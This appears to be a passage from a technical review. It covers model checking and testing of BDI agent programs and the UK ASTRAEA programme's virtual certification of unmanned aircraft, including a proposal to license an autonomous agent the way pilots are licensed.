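The agent's own choices multiply the number of possible executions. If an agent has two intentions of ten steps each and can carry out the next step of either one in any cycle, it can complete the twenty steps in 184,756 different orders, the number of ways to choose ten of the twenty cycles for one of the intentions.

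Nested plans make the number grow faster still. Suppose every goal has j plans whose guards hold and every plan has k subgoals, down to a depth of d levels. The number of ways to achieve the top goal is

n(d) = j · n(d−1)^k, with n(0) = 1

because the agent picks one of j plans, and each way of achieving one subgoal can go with each way of achieving the others. With two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, there are 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 ways at depths one to four, even if no plan ever fails.

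A model checker stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already visited, so it does not have to follow all these paths to the end. In the example with two intentions, the state may depend only on how many steps of each the agent has completed, from 0 to 10. The 184,756 orders then pass through only 11 × 11 = 121 states. The saving is smaller if the order of the steps also affects the state, for instance because both intentions overwrite the same belief. Testing cannot save work this way, because each test follows one path from start to finish.

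### Why failure recovery makes testing so hard

Suppose a goal has two plans, one with actions a, b and c, and the other with actions d and e. If no action can fail, there are two paths. But when a plan fails, a BDI agent typically tries another plan for the same goal. It may do a, fail at b, and then switch to d and e. If any action can fail, there are 19 paths, including those in which both plans fail.

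Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, used such counts to measure how hard BDI programs are to test, based on how many tests would be needed to cover every path. Many testers consider covering every path impractical, mainly because a program with loops has infinitely many paths. Winikoff and Cranefield replied that their programs had no loops, and that an agent's history matters because a plan may work differently if a failed plan has changed the agent's surroundings.

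Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, added a much weaker standard called "all edges", which requires the tests to take every branch at least once but not every combination of branches. The table gives his results for four program shapes. The column for paths without failures comes from the formula above.

| Plans per goal, subgoals per plan, depth | Paths if nothing fails | Successful paths with recovery | Tests to cover all edges |
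|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 141 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1.6 million | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 10,777 |

The smallest program has 42 plans, making it roughly the size of the 2011 Executive. It has about 2.4 × 10¹³ paths, including those that end in failure. Testing every path would take nearly 800 years at a thousand tests a second, whereas 141 tests cover all its edges.

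Winikoff also found that switching off failure recovery hardly reduced the number of tests needed to cover every edge. Recovery therefore adds few branches but an enormous number of histories. The Executive's fuel fault shows why this matters. Ordinary simulated flights would have run the faulty plan, but it did no harm unless fuel was short.

BDI programs also usually need more tests than conventional programs of the same size. A conventional program with 62 statements needs at most 62 tests to cover all edges, or 122 with a realistic amount of error-handling code, while the BDI program with 62 actions needs 141. The exception was one of the four shapes, for which the conventional program could need 6,940 tests and the BDI program 1,585.

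These results are a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but they do not show that model checking will succeed. Recovery from failed plans makes model checking harder too. The agent has to remember which plans it has tried, and failed plans leave different changes behind, so fewer execution paths meet in the same state. Winikoff and Cranefield themselves thought in 2014 that formal methods for agents were not yet ready for real applications.

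### Building the graph once

AJPF spends most of its time running the agent's Java code to build a graph of states, and it rebuilds the graph for every new requirement. Dennis and colleagues developed a two-stage method in which AJPF builds the graph and exports it to another checker. Each state becomes a number with a list of facts marked true or false, and each transition becomes a change from one number to another.

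They tried this with Spin on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites. Messages from the satellites could arrive whenever the agent acted. The simplest of six requirements was that the agent never believes something bad has happened. The others added conditions, for example that whenever the agent has told a satellite its assigned position, the agent eventually believes the satellite is keeping to that position.

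| Requirement | AJPF alone | AJPF and Spin together | Spin's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 21 s | 4 s |
| Fifth | 22 min 14 s | 22 min 10 s | 16 s |
| Sixth | crashed | 22 min 27 s | 24 s |

Exporting the graph saves almost no time for a single requirement, unless the requirement is too complex for AJPF's own LTL checker. Reusing the graph for several requirements saves more. AJPF alone took about 80 minutes to check the first five requirements. If Spin's times stayed roughly the same, it could check all six in about 23 minutes using a single graph that contained all the necessary facts.

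The developer has to choose which facts to track before exporting the graph, because the graph contains no other information about the agent's beliefs. Checking a requirement that mentions a new fact requires building a new graph, and tracking more facts makes the graph slower to build.

To export a graph for general use, AJPF still has to run the agent through every branch, and it can no longer stop early. If the requirement is ◇p, AJPF can normally abandon a path as soon as p is true, but a general-purpose graph has to include what happens afterwards. For the largest of several test aircraft, AJPF explored 343 states when checking one requirement directly and 408 when exporting the graph. Property-based slicing would also be difficult to use with such a graph, because it removes plans that are irrelevant to one particular requirement.

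A regulator would also have to trust the export code and Spin. Dennis and colleagues warned that the tools might need to be qualified separately and again in combination, which can be expensive. They argued that the export reduces confidence only slightly, because AJPF's LTL checker already worked on the same kind of graph and Spin's is better established. They also suggested that AJPF could save its graphs and read them back in, which would avoid the extra tool but lose Spin's speed and reliability.

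### Using the agent's own interpreter

Researchers have developed separate checkers for GOAL, one of the languages that AJPF supports. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) reports that Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk built one in 2010 directly on a program interpreter. The interpreter computes the next states, and the checker tests the requirement on them. This avoids translating the program, but the checker is new software that a regulator would have to trust. It was faster than AJPF on a block-stacking problem with a single agent whose actions had predictable results. However, it visited every state and had no technique for reducing their number, and its developers tested it only on single agents.

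Yang and Holvoet combined established model checkers with an interpreter for vGOAL, their version of GOAL for specifying decisions with an emphasis on safety. Their tool uses the interpreter's decision procedure to build the state graph, then passes it to NuSMV, which checks whether a property holds, or to Storm, which calculates probabilities.

The test system has three warehouse robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. A fourth agent controls access to locations to prevent collisions. Each robot can pick up, drop, charge or move, and any of these actions can fail.

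| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to build the graph | Time for NuSMV to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,338 | 3 min 33 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 22,572 | 1 h 45 min | 3 min 45 s |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min |

Building the graph is again the bottleneck. When the number of deliveries rose from one to three, the number of states grew about 14-fold, but the building time grew 117-fold. The tool saves some work by reusing decisions already calculated for the same beliefs and current goals.

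For large systems, Yang and Holvoet offered a quicker search for errors that checks each robot alone with its full list of deliveries, and then all three robots together with one delivery each, in every combination. For the largest case, these 11 smaller checks took 25 minutes instead of more than seven hours. An error found this way means that the full specification is faulty, but finding none does not prove it correct. For instance, one robot's second delivery might conflict with another robot's first, a situation that none of the smaller checks includes.

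Yang and Holvoet also proved on paper that their graphs match the definition of vGOAL, a kind of proof that the AIL's developers had not given for their interpreters. But the proof covers the algorithms, not the code, and one of the printed algorithms has an error. It is supposed to divide the probabilities of leaving each state by their total so that they add up to 1, but it never resets the total between states. If the probabilities for the first two states are already correct, it halves those for the second. The software presumably does reset the total, but an assessor would have to check the code.

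It is also unclear how much faster vGOAL is than AJPF, because Yang and Holvoet compared their times with published times for other programs run on other computers. They left a direct comparison with Gwendolen and AJPF to future work.

### Removing choices from the language

Izzo and colleagues instead designed a simpler agent language with fewer states to explore. In each cycle, an agent in their Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) system responds to every event and carries out the next action of every intention. Two intentions of ten steps therefore advance together in one order, instead of 184,756 possible orders. An agent also cannot run two copies of the same plan at once, so one number per plan is enough to record its progress.

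A compiler translates the agent and a description of its environment into a PRISM model. PRISM still has to handle every reachable combination of beliefs, events and plan positions, and a regulator would have to trust the compiler.

If an agent advances every intention at once, its plan for avoiding an intruder may turn the aircraft right while its plan for following the route turns it left. The error that Webster and colleagues planted in their 2011 agent had this effect. In LISA, the programmer can interrupt a plan but has to remember to do so.

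Izzo and colleagues gave a proof that if all plans have different triggering conditions, the agent never has to choose between plans, which makes the model simpler. A triggering condition consists of an event and a guard. Their requirement is slightly too weak, because plans for the same event also need guards that exclude each other. For example, if one plan requires low fuel and another requires bad weather, their triggering conditions differ, but both plans apply when fuel is low in bad weather, and the agent has to choose.

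### Checking sets of states

AJPF and the vGOAL tool build their graphs one state at a time. A symbolic checker can avoid this by using a formula to represent a whole set of states. Dinh and Holvoet, in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, compared five checkers on the decision rules of a real drone that inspects pylons. The rules form a table of 16 variables with 221,184 combinations of values. For each combination, the table gives the actions the drone should take.

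Dinh and Holvoet first used an algorithm to condense the table into short formulas. Of the five checkers, NuSMV and Alloy could verify every requirement, but Spin and two others could not. NuSMV works symbolically, while Alloy uses bounded checking, which looks for violations in executions up to a set length.

This suggests that symbolic checking could help with agents too, but the drone's rules are not a BDI program. The drone's decisions depend only on the current values of the variables, whereas a BDI agent also has a stack of unfinished steps for each intention. Exporting a finished graph to NuSMV does not avoid the state-space problem, because another tool must first visit every state to build the graph. Dennis and colleagues hoped to export models in a form that would make better use of symbolic methods, but left this to future work.

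The drone study also shows that a faster checker does not remove the need for assumptions. Dinh and Holvoet started with none and added them as the checker found counterexamples. For example, they had to assume that the drone changes location only while flying. They also required the drone to always notify its operator of a low battery. It cannot do so without a communication link, so they assumed that the link is never lost, even though an autonomous aircraft needs verified decisions most when it loses the link.

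### Adding probabilities

Even a complete search does not show how likely a violation is. Webster and colleagues addressed this in their 2011 PRISM model by assigning probabilities to the model's branches. When an approaching aircraft triggered a message during normal flight, the modelled aircraft turned right to avoid the other aircraft with probability 0.95 and carried on as before with probability 0.05.

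PRISM calculated a probability of 0.867 that this aircraft would follow the head-on rule, whereas a conventional model checker would have shown only that the aircraft could break it.

Webster and colleagues modelled missed aircraft but not false alarms, which they thought would matter less for this rule. A false alarm could still make the aircraft break another rule, for example by turning right near an aerodrome when there was nothing to avoid.

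They had written this PRISM model by hand, so 0.867 was not a result about their Gwendolen agent. The two-stage method can calculate such figures from the agent's own program. The Java class that gives the checker one branch for each outcome of a random event also stores each outcome's probability, which AJPF records in the graph.

Dennis and colleagues tested this on a program with 22 plans, divided between an aircraft agent and an air traffic control agent. As in the toy aircraft example, a sensor that was 90% reliable gave the aircraft a 90% probability of evading a possible collision. For the largest version of the program, AJPF took 19 seconds to build the graph and PRISM took 1.3 seconds to check it.

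Adding probabilities does not make the graph smaller, and it requires a probability for every uncertain event. Engineers can measure how often a sensor misses an aircraft, but they may have no reliable estimate of how often a controller will refuse clearance. The models that Izzo and colleagues used can leave some choices without assigned probabilities. PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probability of an outcome across all the ways of making those choices. In LISA, these choices are between the agent's plans. If developers treated the controller's decisions in the same way, they could give a regulator a worst-case figure without guessing how the controller behaves.

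### Testing the same program in simulation

Simulation is an alternative when a program is too large to check exhaustively, but developers often have to rewrite a BDI agent to run it in a simulator, so they may not be testing the program they will deploy. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids this rewriting. The agent receives the time, random numbers, percepts and messages through an interface that the simulator and the real platform each implement, so the same agent program runs on both.

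A discrete-event simulator moves from one event to the next, and the developer has to decide how much of an agent's reasoning cycle counts as one event. Baiardi and colleagues tried three settings with simulated drones that were supposed to keep a circular formation around a moving leader:

| What counts as one event | Result |
|---|---|
| A full cycle of every agent | the drones keep a regular formation |
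| A full cycle of one agent | the formation is much less regular |
| One phase of one agent's cycle: sensing, deciding or acting | the drones lose the formation |

With the coarsest setting, all the drones go through their cycles in step. With the finest, one drone can move while another is still deciding what to do, so the one still deciding may act on outdated information. The finest setting is more realistic because real drones run independently. Baiardi and colleagues deliberately wrote a program that depended on the drones staying in step, so the experiment shows that a coarse simulation can hide a fault, but not how often this happens. They also ran the program outside the simulator, as ordinary software on a computer rather than on real drones.

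Model checkers for agent programs can reduce the number of states by treating several operations as a single step. The AgentSpeak tools treated each stage of the reasoning cycle as indivisible, and AJPF groups some of the interpreter's internal steps. With larger steps, however, a proof may miss faults that occur when something changes partway through a step.

Simulation can include time and movement, which AJPF largely leaves out, but simulated flights cover only a sample of what could happen. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft fails less than once in a billion flying hours, a developer would need about three billion simulated hours without a failure. The simulated flights would also have to be representative of real ones.

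### The size of verified programs

The programs in these studies are still small, although the number of states is a poor guide to their complexity:

| Program | Tools | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cleaning robots | Spin | 333,413 | 66 s |
| Cruise control for a car | AJPF | 949 | 19 min |
| 2014 aircraft Executive, repaired fuel property | AJPF | 365 | 1 h 59 min |
| Aircraft and air traffic control, largest version | AJPF and PRISM | 408 | 20 s |
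| Three warehouse robots, three deliveries each | vGOAL and NuSMV | 45,743 | 7 h 21 min |

The cleaning robots have the most states, but they are among the oldest and simplest examples. A state in Spin may also represent much less of an agent's reasoning than one in AJPF, and the developers used different computers over about 20 years.

Among the later programs, the warehouse system has by far the most states. It includes several agents and many possible failures, but each robot has only four kinds of action and at most three deliveries to make. In the earlier account by Webster and colleagues, the 2011 Executive had 36 plans, and AJPF could check it against individual rules in minutes or hours. AJPF took around 12 hours to check the platoon agent, and could not check it with two more procedures added.

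A check that takes a day might be acceptable for certifying an aircraft, but the time grows quickly when the program has more to do. In the warehouse, going from two deliveries per robot to three made the graph take four times as long to build, so a computer four times as fast would only have made up for one extra delivery per robot.

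## The ASTRAEA programme and virtual certification

While the Liverpool group was checking its simulated aircraft, a much larger British programme, ASTRAEA (Autonomous Systems Technology Related Airborne Evaluation and Assessment), was working with the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) on the evidence needed to certify an unmanned aircraft. The programme aimed to let unmanned aircraft fly routinely among piloted ones instead of in airspace set aside for them.

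### Partners, money and dates

Seven companies ran the programme: Agent Oriented Software (AOS), BAE Systems, Cobham, EADS (later Airbus), QinetiQ, Rolls-Royce and Thales. About 100 companies and universities contributed to the first phase. Industry paid roughly half the cost, and public bodies such as the Technology Strategy Board and the Welsh Assembly Government paid the rest.

| Phase | Dates | Budget | Main work |
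|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2006 to about 2009 | £32 million | twelve research topics and simulated missions |
| 2 | 2010 to 2013 | £30 million | flight tests |
| 3a | January 2014 to mid-2015 | £1.26 million | virtual certification |

Accounts of the programme give conflicting dates. *An Intelligent Agent Based Autonomous Mission Management System for UAVs* (Gunetti, 2011), a doctoral thesis that grew out of ASTRAEA, puts the launch in 2006. I-Connect007's *Engineers Begin Next Phase of Unmanned Aircraft Technologies Trials in Flying Testbed* dates the programme from 2008 to 2013. The 2013 end date fits the second phase, but 2008 is too late for the start, because BAE Systems flew a simulated mission under the programme in December 2006.

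The start of the second phase is also unclear. AIN's *Group seeks approval for civil UAVs* (2009) reported in June 2009 that it had just begun, with £32 million, but Shephard's *ASTRAEA drives forward on next steps to open the airspace to UAS* (2010) reports that it was launched in July 2010, with £30 million. The later date is more likely, because Shephard's *Landmark Demonstration of Unmanned Flight* gives £32 million as the budget for the first phase, and Shephard's *ASTRAEA reaches initial goals despite future uncertainty* had warned of a funding gap after that phase. The two budgets total £62 million, which fits the account in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* by the programme's director, Dopping-Hepenstal, who wrote that the companies had invested more than £30 million and that the Technology Strategy Board had matched it.

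The third phase, described in the Aerospace Technology Institute's *ASTREA3a*, was an 18-month project that began in January 2014 with about 4% of the second phase's budget. According to Shephard's *Industry stands by for next ASTRAEA phase*, the companies were costing a further stage, 3B, but it never received government money. FlightGlobal reported that the government's business department withdrew in September 2015 to focus on smaller-scale initiatives. The decision was about funding, and FlightGlobal reported no CAA finding that the technology was unsafe. A year later, BAE Systems announced that it would spend £400,000 of its own money on 17 more flights.

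### Simulated missions from ParcAberporth

The December 2006 mission took place in a simulator at BAE's site in Warton, Lancashire. Patchett and Sastry describe it in *Decision Architectures for Uninhabited Autonomous Air Systems* as a routine search and rescue. In 2008 the seven companies connected their software to a single simulator at ParcAberporth in West Wales and flew two longer missions.

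In one, the aircraft searched an area of North Wales and landed on Anglesey. In the other, it followed existing airways to Sumburgh in Shetland and avoided other aircraft on the way. The team then tested its response to a bird strike and to running short of fuel. (Dopping-Hepenstal's article has the second mission ending at Inverness. Sumburgh is more likely, because Patchett and Sastry had planned a mission there and AIN reported it as the destination a year after the event.)

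A human commander and a remote pilot oversaw both missions and decided how much authority to give the aircraft. ASTRAEA described this authority on the Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT) scale, which runs from level 0, where the pilot has full authority, to level 5, where the system has full authority and the pilot only supervises or interrupts. At the levels in between, the system may, for instance, propose an action that the pilot can approve or veto.

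The programme chose to vary the aircraft's level of autonomy as circumstances changed, which would complicate any proof about its decisions. For example, if an agent proposes a turn and the radio link fails before the pilot answers, the agent must recognise that it may now act alone and stop waiting for approval. A model checker could explore this case only if the environment model allows the link to fail at that moment.

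### A converted airliner over the Irish Sea

For the flight tests, BAE Systems modified a Jetstream 31, a 16-seat turboprop airliner, so that it could fly as if it were unmanned while two pilots sat in the cockpit. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft had a video camera in the cockpit and an infrared camera under the fuselage to detect other aircraft and bad weather, and a receiver for the positions that many aircraft broadcast. Three ordinary PCs in the cabin processed the data and sent commands to the autopilot through a separate unit. A satellite link connected the aircraft with the ground.

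Over the Irish Sea, an intruder aircraft crossed the Jetstream's path and the system had to respond. The engineers also practised forced landings, for which the software chose the site. BAE Systems' *Surrogate UAV prepares for maiden flight in UK airspace* (June 2012) announced tests in which the aircraft would recognise clouds in camera images and route itself around them.

Dopping-Hepenstal later wrote that simple video cameras with suitable software had matched a pilot's ability to spot other aircraft, even against the backdrop of a city. He also said that the priority was avoiding an unmanageable number of false alarms, but he gave neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The Liverpool proofs needed to assume that the sensor reports every intruder, and an engineer could not use the trials to support that assumption without such figures.

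The pilots on board flew every take-off and landing by hand. Darren Ansell, an engineering manager at BAE, told FlightGlobal that these manoeuvres were relatively simple and posed no challenge for automation. That may be true of controlling the aircraft, but an aircraft also has to follow rules on the ground, such as waiting for clearance before it taxies or takes off. The trials concentrated on the flight between take-off and landing, so Webster and colleagues' proofs about clearance concern decisions that the Jetstream's software did not have to make.

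### From Warton to Inverness

In April 2013 the Jetstream flew 500 miles from Warton to Inverness through shared airspace. According to AVweb's *Twin Turboprop Flies By Remote Control*, the two pilots on board handled only take-off and landing, and an operator on the ground controlled the aircraft in between. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, directed it as it would any other flight.

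Accounts of this flight do not list which functions were autonomous at each stage. BAE Systems had described a system that could avoid other aircraft and bad weather and relay controllers' instructions to the remote pilot, but the collision-avoidance function may not have been used during the flight. Dopping-Hepenstal explained that in controlled airspace, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and the detect-and-avoid system acts only if something fails.

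In uncontrolled airspace, the system warns the remote pilot about a possible collision. It manoeuvres by itself only if no instruction arrives, for example because the link has failed. The Inverness flight thus mainly demonstrated long-distance remote command, with onboard automation. The Irish Sea trials are better evidence that the aircraft could respond to an intruder, although the engineers had arranged those encounters.

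Expectations had also become more modest. In 2009 the consortium hoped for first uses, such as border surveillance, by 2012. During the flight tests, Dopping-Hepenstal told FlightGlobal that ASTRAEA aimed to develop the technology and a better understanding of the problem together with the regulators, not to win approval for unmanned aircraft in general airspace. He expected that approval towards the end of the decade.

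### Certifying an aircraft on paper

ASTRAEA's way round the impasse between designers and regulators was virtual certification, a rehearsal of the certification process for an aircraft that existed only in documents. Put together from several accounts, the process works like this:

1. **Choose a baseline.** The team took the Jetstream 31, which already met the European standard for aircraft of its size. Patchett and colleagues describe the starting point as an analogue of CS-23, the European certification code for light and commuter aircraft.
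2. **Take the pilot out.** In Phelps, in *European Drone Programs Are on Course*, Dopping-Hepenstal put this as two questions: what would the conversion remove from the aircraft, and what would it have to add? Removing the pilot removes a pair of eyes, so the aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid system. It also removes someone who can smell smoke or feel an unusual vibration.
3. **Amend the documents.** Wherever a new or modified system affects the Jetstream's existing certification documents, the team rewrites them.
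4. **Plan the evidence.** The programme divided the new technology into detect and avoid, autonomy, communications, and ground operations. Each area was to have a certification plan, functional specifications, a preliminary hazard analysis and a compliance checklist, which matches each requirement with the means of showing that the aircraft meets it.
5. **Write special conditions.** These are extra requirements for features that the rules for manned aircraft do not cover, such as the control link, the level of autonomy and recovery from emergencies.
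6. **Consult the regulator.** The CAA reviews the documents and comments on them.

In August 2011, *UK moving fast toward virtual pilots* (Mortimer, 2011) reported that working groups from ASTRAEA and the CAA were drafting standards for a "virtual pilot", the software that makes the aircraft's decisions. One special condition could produce an exact requirement. The virtual pilot had to keep working if an engine failure cut off the main power supply, so the aircraft would need either two engines or a back-up supply.

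Besides a back-up supply, which an inspector can test, the draft standards were to require software that makes "rational decisions" from its sensor data. That requirement is much harder to test until somebody defines "rational". The Liverpool formulas offer one way to define it, because each specifies what the agent must decide in a given situation.

Andrew Lucas, the managing director of AOS, thought the new standards could be in force within 18 months. More than three years later, in January 2015, Patchett and colleagues still described the special conditions, including those for autonomy, as work to be done.

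A fault tree, a diagram that starts with an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it, shows where a proof about an agent might fit in a hazard analysis. *The ASTRAEA Virtual Certification Process and the Use of Fault Trees* (Miller, Gorry and Herbert, 2012) uses one to analyse the sense-and-avoid system. In a much simplified tree, the aircraft fails to avoid an intruder if the sensor misses it, the software makes the wrong decision or the aircraft does not carry out the manoeuvre. A proof that rules out every wrong decision removes the second branch, but engineers need other evidence for the other two. Suppose the sensor misses 5% of intruders and the manoeuvre independently fails 0.1% of the time. Even with that proof, the aircraft fails in about 5.1% of encounters.

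The CAA could point out gaps without committing itself to approve anything, and a favourable comment did not give a manufacturer a certificate. The Aerospace Technology Institute credits the third phase with insights into virtual certification and support for European standards, but names no requirement that the CAA adopted as a result. It also reports that changing attitudes to unmanned aircraft in shared airspace proved harder than developing the technology. This summary comes from the project's funders and participants, so it is better evidence of what they found difficult than of how far they persuaded the regulator.

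### What simulation could add

Patchett and colleagues also used "virtual certification" to mean gathering evidence about an aircraft in simulated environments before it flies, which is broader than reviewing documents. They proposed to begin by formally verifying the decision-making software against a logical specification. This order makes sense because fixing a logical fault would make any earlier simulations out of date.

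Engineers would next connect the verified software to simple models of the aircraft and run it through many combinations of weather, traffic and sensor performance. They would measure, for instance, how well it followed the Rules of the Air, and use random sampling to estimate the probability of failures. They would then use more detailed flight models to refine the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The study of the 500-foot rule did this on a small scale, and its comparison with a flight simulator exposed an error in the simpler model. Finally, they would show regulators the main results in real-time simulation.

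Even so, the three Liverpool researchers thought it "unlikely that a UAS will ever be certified using evidence generated virtually". They expected the test team to use the simulations to decide where to concentrate its flights. If the software performs well in calm weather but badly when two intruder aircraft appear in poor visibility, the team can spend its flying hours on the second case. On this view, model checking comes at the beginning of a long process and cannot replace the flight tests at the end.

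### Whether ASTRAEA used BDI agents

Two of ASTRAEA's twelve original research topics were close to what the Liverpool group studied. One was to develop a certifiable onboard system that would replicate "all the reasoning functions of the pilot". The other was to assess what level of good airmanship an unmanned aircraft needed. The programme had several decision-making systems, and the evidence about each differs.

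At BAE Systems, Patchett and Sastry reviewed two BDI systems, JACK and JAM, along with designs from robotics and avionics. They judged three other designs particularly suitable and combined the main features of those three in their own system. They planned to test it by giving it and human aircrews the same emergencies in simulators and comparing the responses. Unlike the Liverpool proofs, this would have compared the system directly with pilots, but only in the emergencies the testers chose.

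AOS's work is the most likely to have involved a BDI agent. Mortimer reported that AOS supplied the decision-making software for tests on a surrogate unmanned aircraft, and AOS's *Software Agent Platforms* describes the company's JACK and C-BDI products as built on the BDI model. But Mortimer does not name the product used in the tests, so it is an inference that the software was a BDI program.

Rolls-Royce and the University of Sheffield used Soar, a rule-based system that grew out of a general theory of cognition, to build agents that monitor engine health. Gunetti found the approach feasible but saw no significant advantage over conventional technology, because there are few things a pilot can do about a failing engine. He thought agents would be more useful for managing a whole mission, where a pilot has many more decisions to make.

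No source shows that an ASTRAEA aircraft flew with a BDI agent, or that anyone model checked the programme's code. The Liverpool studies were separate and received funding through the Virtual Engineering Centre.

The two efforts did share people and ideas. Charles Patchett led the BAE group that worked on decision-making for ASTRAEA before he wrote about certification with the Liverpool researchers. His 2007 design has a "Mission Master Executive" that acts as a substitute pilot and works with separate systems for navigation, route planning, air safety and vehicle condition. The Liverpool Executive has a similar role and similar subsystems, and in the 2014 study it also flew to Sumburgh. These similarities suggest the Liverpool group modelled the kind of aircraft the industry had in mind. But their proofs apply to a Gwendolen program they wrote themselves, and BAE's Executive was different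 software.

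## The proposal to license an autonomous agent as pilots are licensed

In its virtual certification, ASTRAEA started from requirements modelled on those for manned light and commuter aircraft and worked out what had to change when the pilot was removed. Such requirements cover very little of what a pilot decides, so the Liverpool researchers proposed holding the agent to the standard of a licensed pilot.

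### The argument in steps

Webster and colleagues set out most of the argument in 2011, and Patchett and colleagues added to it in 2015:

1. British guidance required unmanned aircraft to meet at least the same safety and operational standards as manned ones. Webster and colleagues took this as their starting point.
2. Manufacturers already have an established way to certify an airframe and its automatic flight control system. Webster and colleagues concluded that the main difference in an unmanned aircraft, and possibly the only one, is the agent and the systems directly attached to it, such as its power supply.
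3. Aircraft certification leaves out the pilot's decisions, as Patchett and colleagues noted. Webster and colleagues observed that licensing covers them instead.
4. The agent takes over these decisions. The manufacturer should therefore show that it would make the same ones as a human pilot should make.
5. Human behaviour is very hard to analyse in general, but pilots have to follow the Rules of the Air. Webster and colleagues therefore proposed to verify that all the agent's choices conform to those rules.

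Step 4 refers to how pilots should behave, so the manufacturer needs no data on how they actually behave. An agent that broke the rules as often as an average pilot would not pass.

Step 2 leaves out the pilot's senses, which the ASTRAEA team also had to consider. However, Webster and colleagues accepted that the sensors and other subsystems would need certification, separately and together.

Step 5 is the most doubtful, because it replaces the licensed pilot with a rule book. Webster and colleagues acknowledged that the rules are imprecise and that some depend on notions such as likelihood or the other pilot's intention. They also said that compliance is evidence for certification but not sufficient on its own. To get a licence, a pilot has to demonstrate much more than compliance with the rules.

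### What a private pilot has to show

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Private pilot licence for aeroplanes* lists the requirements for a licence to command an aeroplane on non-commercial flights. Applicants must be at least 17 and hold a Class 2 medical certificate. They take exams in nine subjects: air law, human performance, meteorology, communications, navigation, principles of flight, operational procedures, flight performance and planning, and general knowledge of the aircraft.

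They also complete 40 hours of flight instruction, up to five of them in a simulator. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (2025) aligned its rules with the international minimum of 40 hours from 1 October 2025. At least ten hours must be supervised solo flying, including a cross-country flight of 270 kilometres or more with landings at two other aerodromes.

The last requirement is a skill test, in which an examiner assesses the applicant flying as pilot in command. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Practical skill test* compares it to a driving test. Applicants must pass the theory exams first, and those passes expire unless the applicant finishes training and passes the skill test within 24 months.

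The Rules of the Air belong mainly to air law, one of the nine theory subjects. Some of the airmanship properties from the 2014 study overlap with other subjects. For example, the requirement to know the fuel level before taxiing relates to flight planning. Even so, the Liverpool proofs cover a small part of what a private pilot has to learn, and a commercial licence, the likely comparison for an aircraft that carries cargo for money, requires more.

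### Following taxi clearance through the licence

In their certification framework, Fisher and colleagues used the comparison with licensing to find requirements. Engineers identify what a human licence assesses, then work out how to assess the same thing in software. Fisher and colleagues suggested simulation and tests of individual components for physical skills, such as the fine adjustments needed to land, and either test scenarios or formal verification for knowledge of procedures and regulations.

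They did not go through the British private licence part by part. The table does this for one task, taxiing with clearance, and is only an illustration:

| Part of the licence | What it helps to show about a pilot | Possible evidence for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Medical certificate | the pilot can see the taxiway and hear the controller | tests of the cameras, radio and computer, including whether they report their own faults |
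| Theory exams | the pilot knows that taxiing requires permission | a proof that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |
| Flying experience | the pilot has practised with an instructor and alone | simulated and supervised taxiing with late, refused and withdrawn clearances |
| Skill test | the pilot can do it with an examiner on board | a demonstration at an aerodrome, with an examiner deciding when clearance arrives |

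The aircraft's equivalent of a pilot's medical exam would have to set a limit on how far its sensors can deteriorate. A University of Maryland dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, uses modelling and simulation to demonstrate an objective measure of whether degraded sensors still give the aircraft enough information for a sound decision. Such a measure might determine when a camera is too dirty for the aircraft to taxi.

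A written exam would not show whether an agent can apply the theory that pilots learn. Fisher and colleagues pointed out that people have limited memories and must understand a subject to answer questions about it, whereas a program could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. An agent could store the sentence "do not taxi without permission" and still taxi without it. AJPF's check of the clearance formula is a better test because it examines whether the agent follows the rule in every modelled situation.

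However, a pilot also takes an exam in communications, which the clearance formula doesn't cover at all. A pilot has to notice whether the controller is addressing this aircraft or another with a similar call sign. In the Liverpool model, the air traffic control subsystem gives the agent messages that have already been interpreted, so the proof doesn't cover the interpretation. Engineers would have to test the speech recognition or data link separately.

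An agent whose plans never change does not improve with flying hours as a student pilot does, and its hundredth taxi in the same conditions gives engineers very little information. To be useful, the hours would have to introduce new conditions, such as a controller withdrawing permission while the aircraft is moving. The test team could then see whether the aircraft stops, which the clearance formula does not cover.

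The aerodrome demonstration would test the radio, agent, Planner and flight control system together. The examiner could clear the aircraft to one holding point and check whether it goes to a different one. The agent's belief about clearance is only true or false, so it cannot reveal that mistake. The examiner would also fail an aircraft that never moved. Fisher and colleagues made a similar point about automated air traffic control, which could prevent all conflicts in the sky by grounding every aircraft. They wanted regulators to specify how much traffic a system must handle as well as what it must avoid.

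### Reactions, rules and principles

No single method can produce all this evidence. Fisher and colleagues divided an autonomous system into three layers, partly so that engineers could choose suitable methods for each. The layers describe kinds of behaviour, and the software does not have to be structured the same way.

- **Reactions** are low-level responses to the environment, like those of an autopilot. For a taxiing aircraft, they include steering along the centre line. Engineers can use testing, or theorem provers such as KeyMaera. Model checking is harder here because the motion is continuous.
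- **Rules** are explicit requirements for normal situations, such as waiting for clearance. Model checking, theorem proving, static analysis, run-time monitoring and testing are all available. Static analysis looks for common faults in a program's code without running it.
- **Principles** are general priorities for situations that the rules do not anticipate. In aviation, they correspond to airmanship. Fisher and colleagues cited the model checking of BDI agents, including agents that rank ethical principles, and run-time "governors" that can veto an action. They knew of no proposals for testing this layer.

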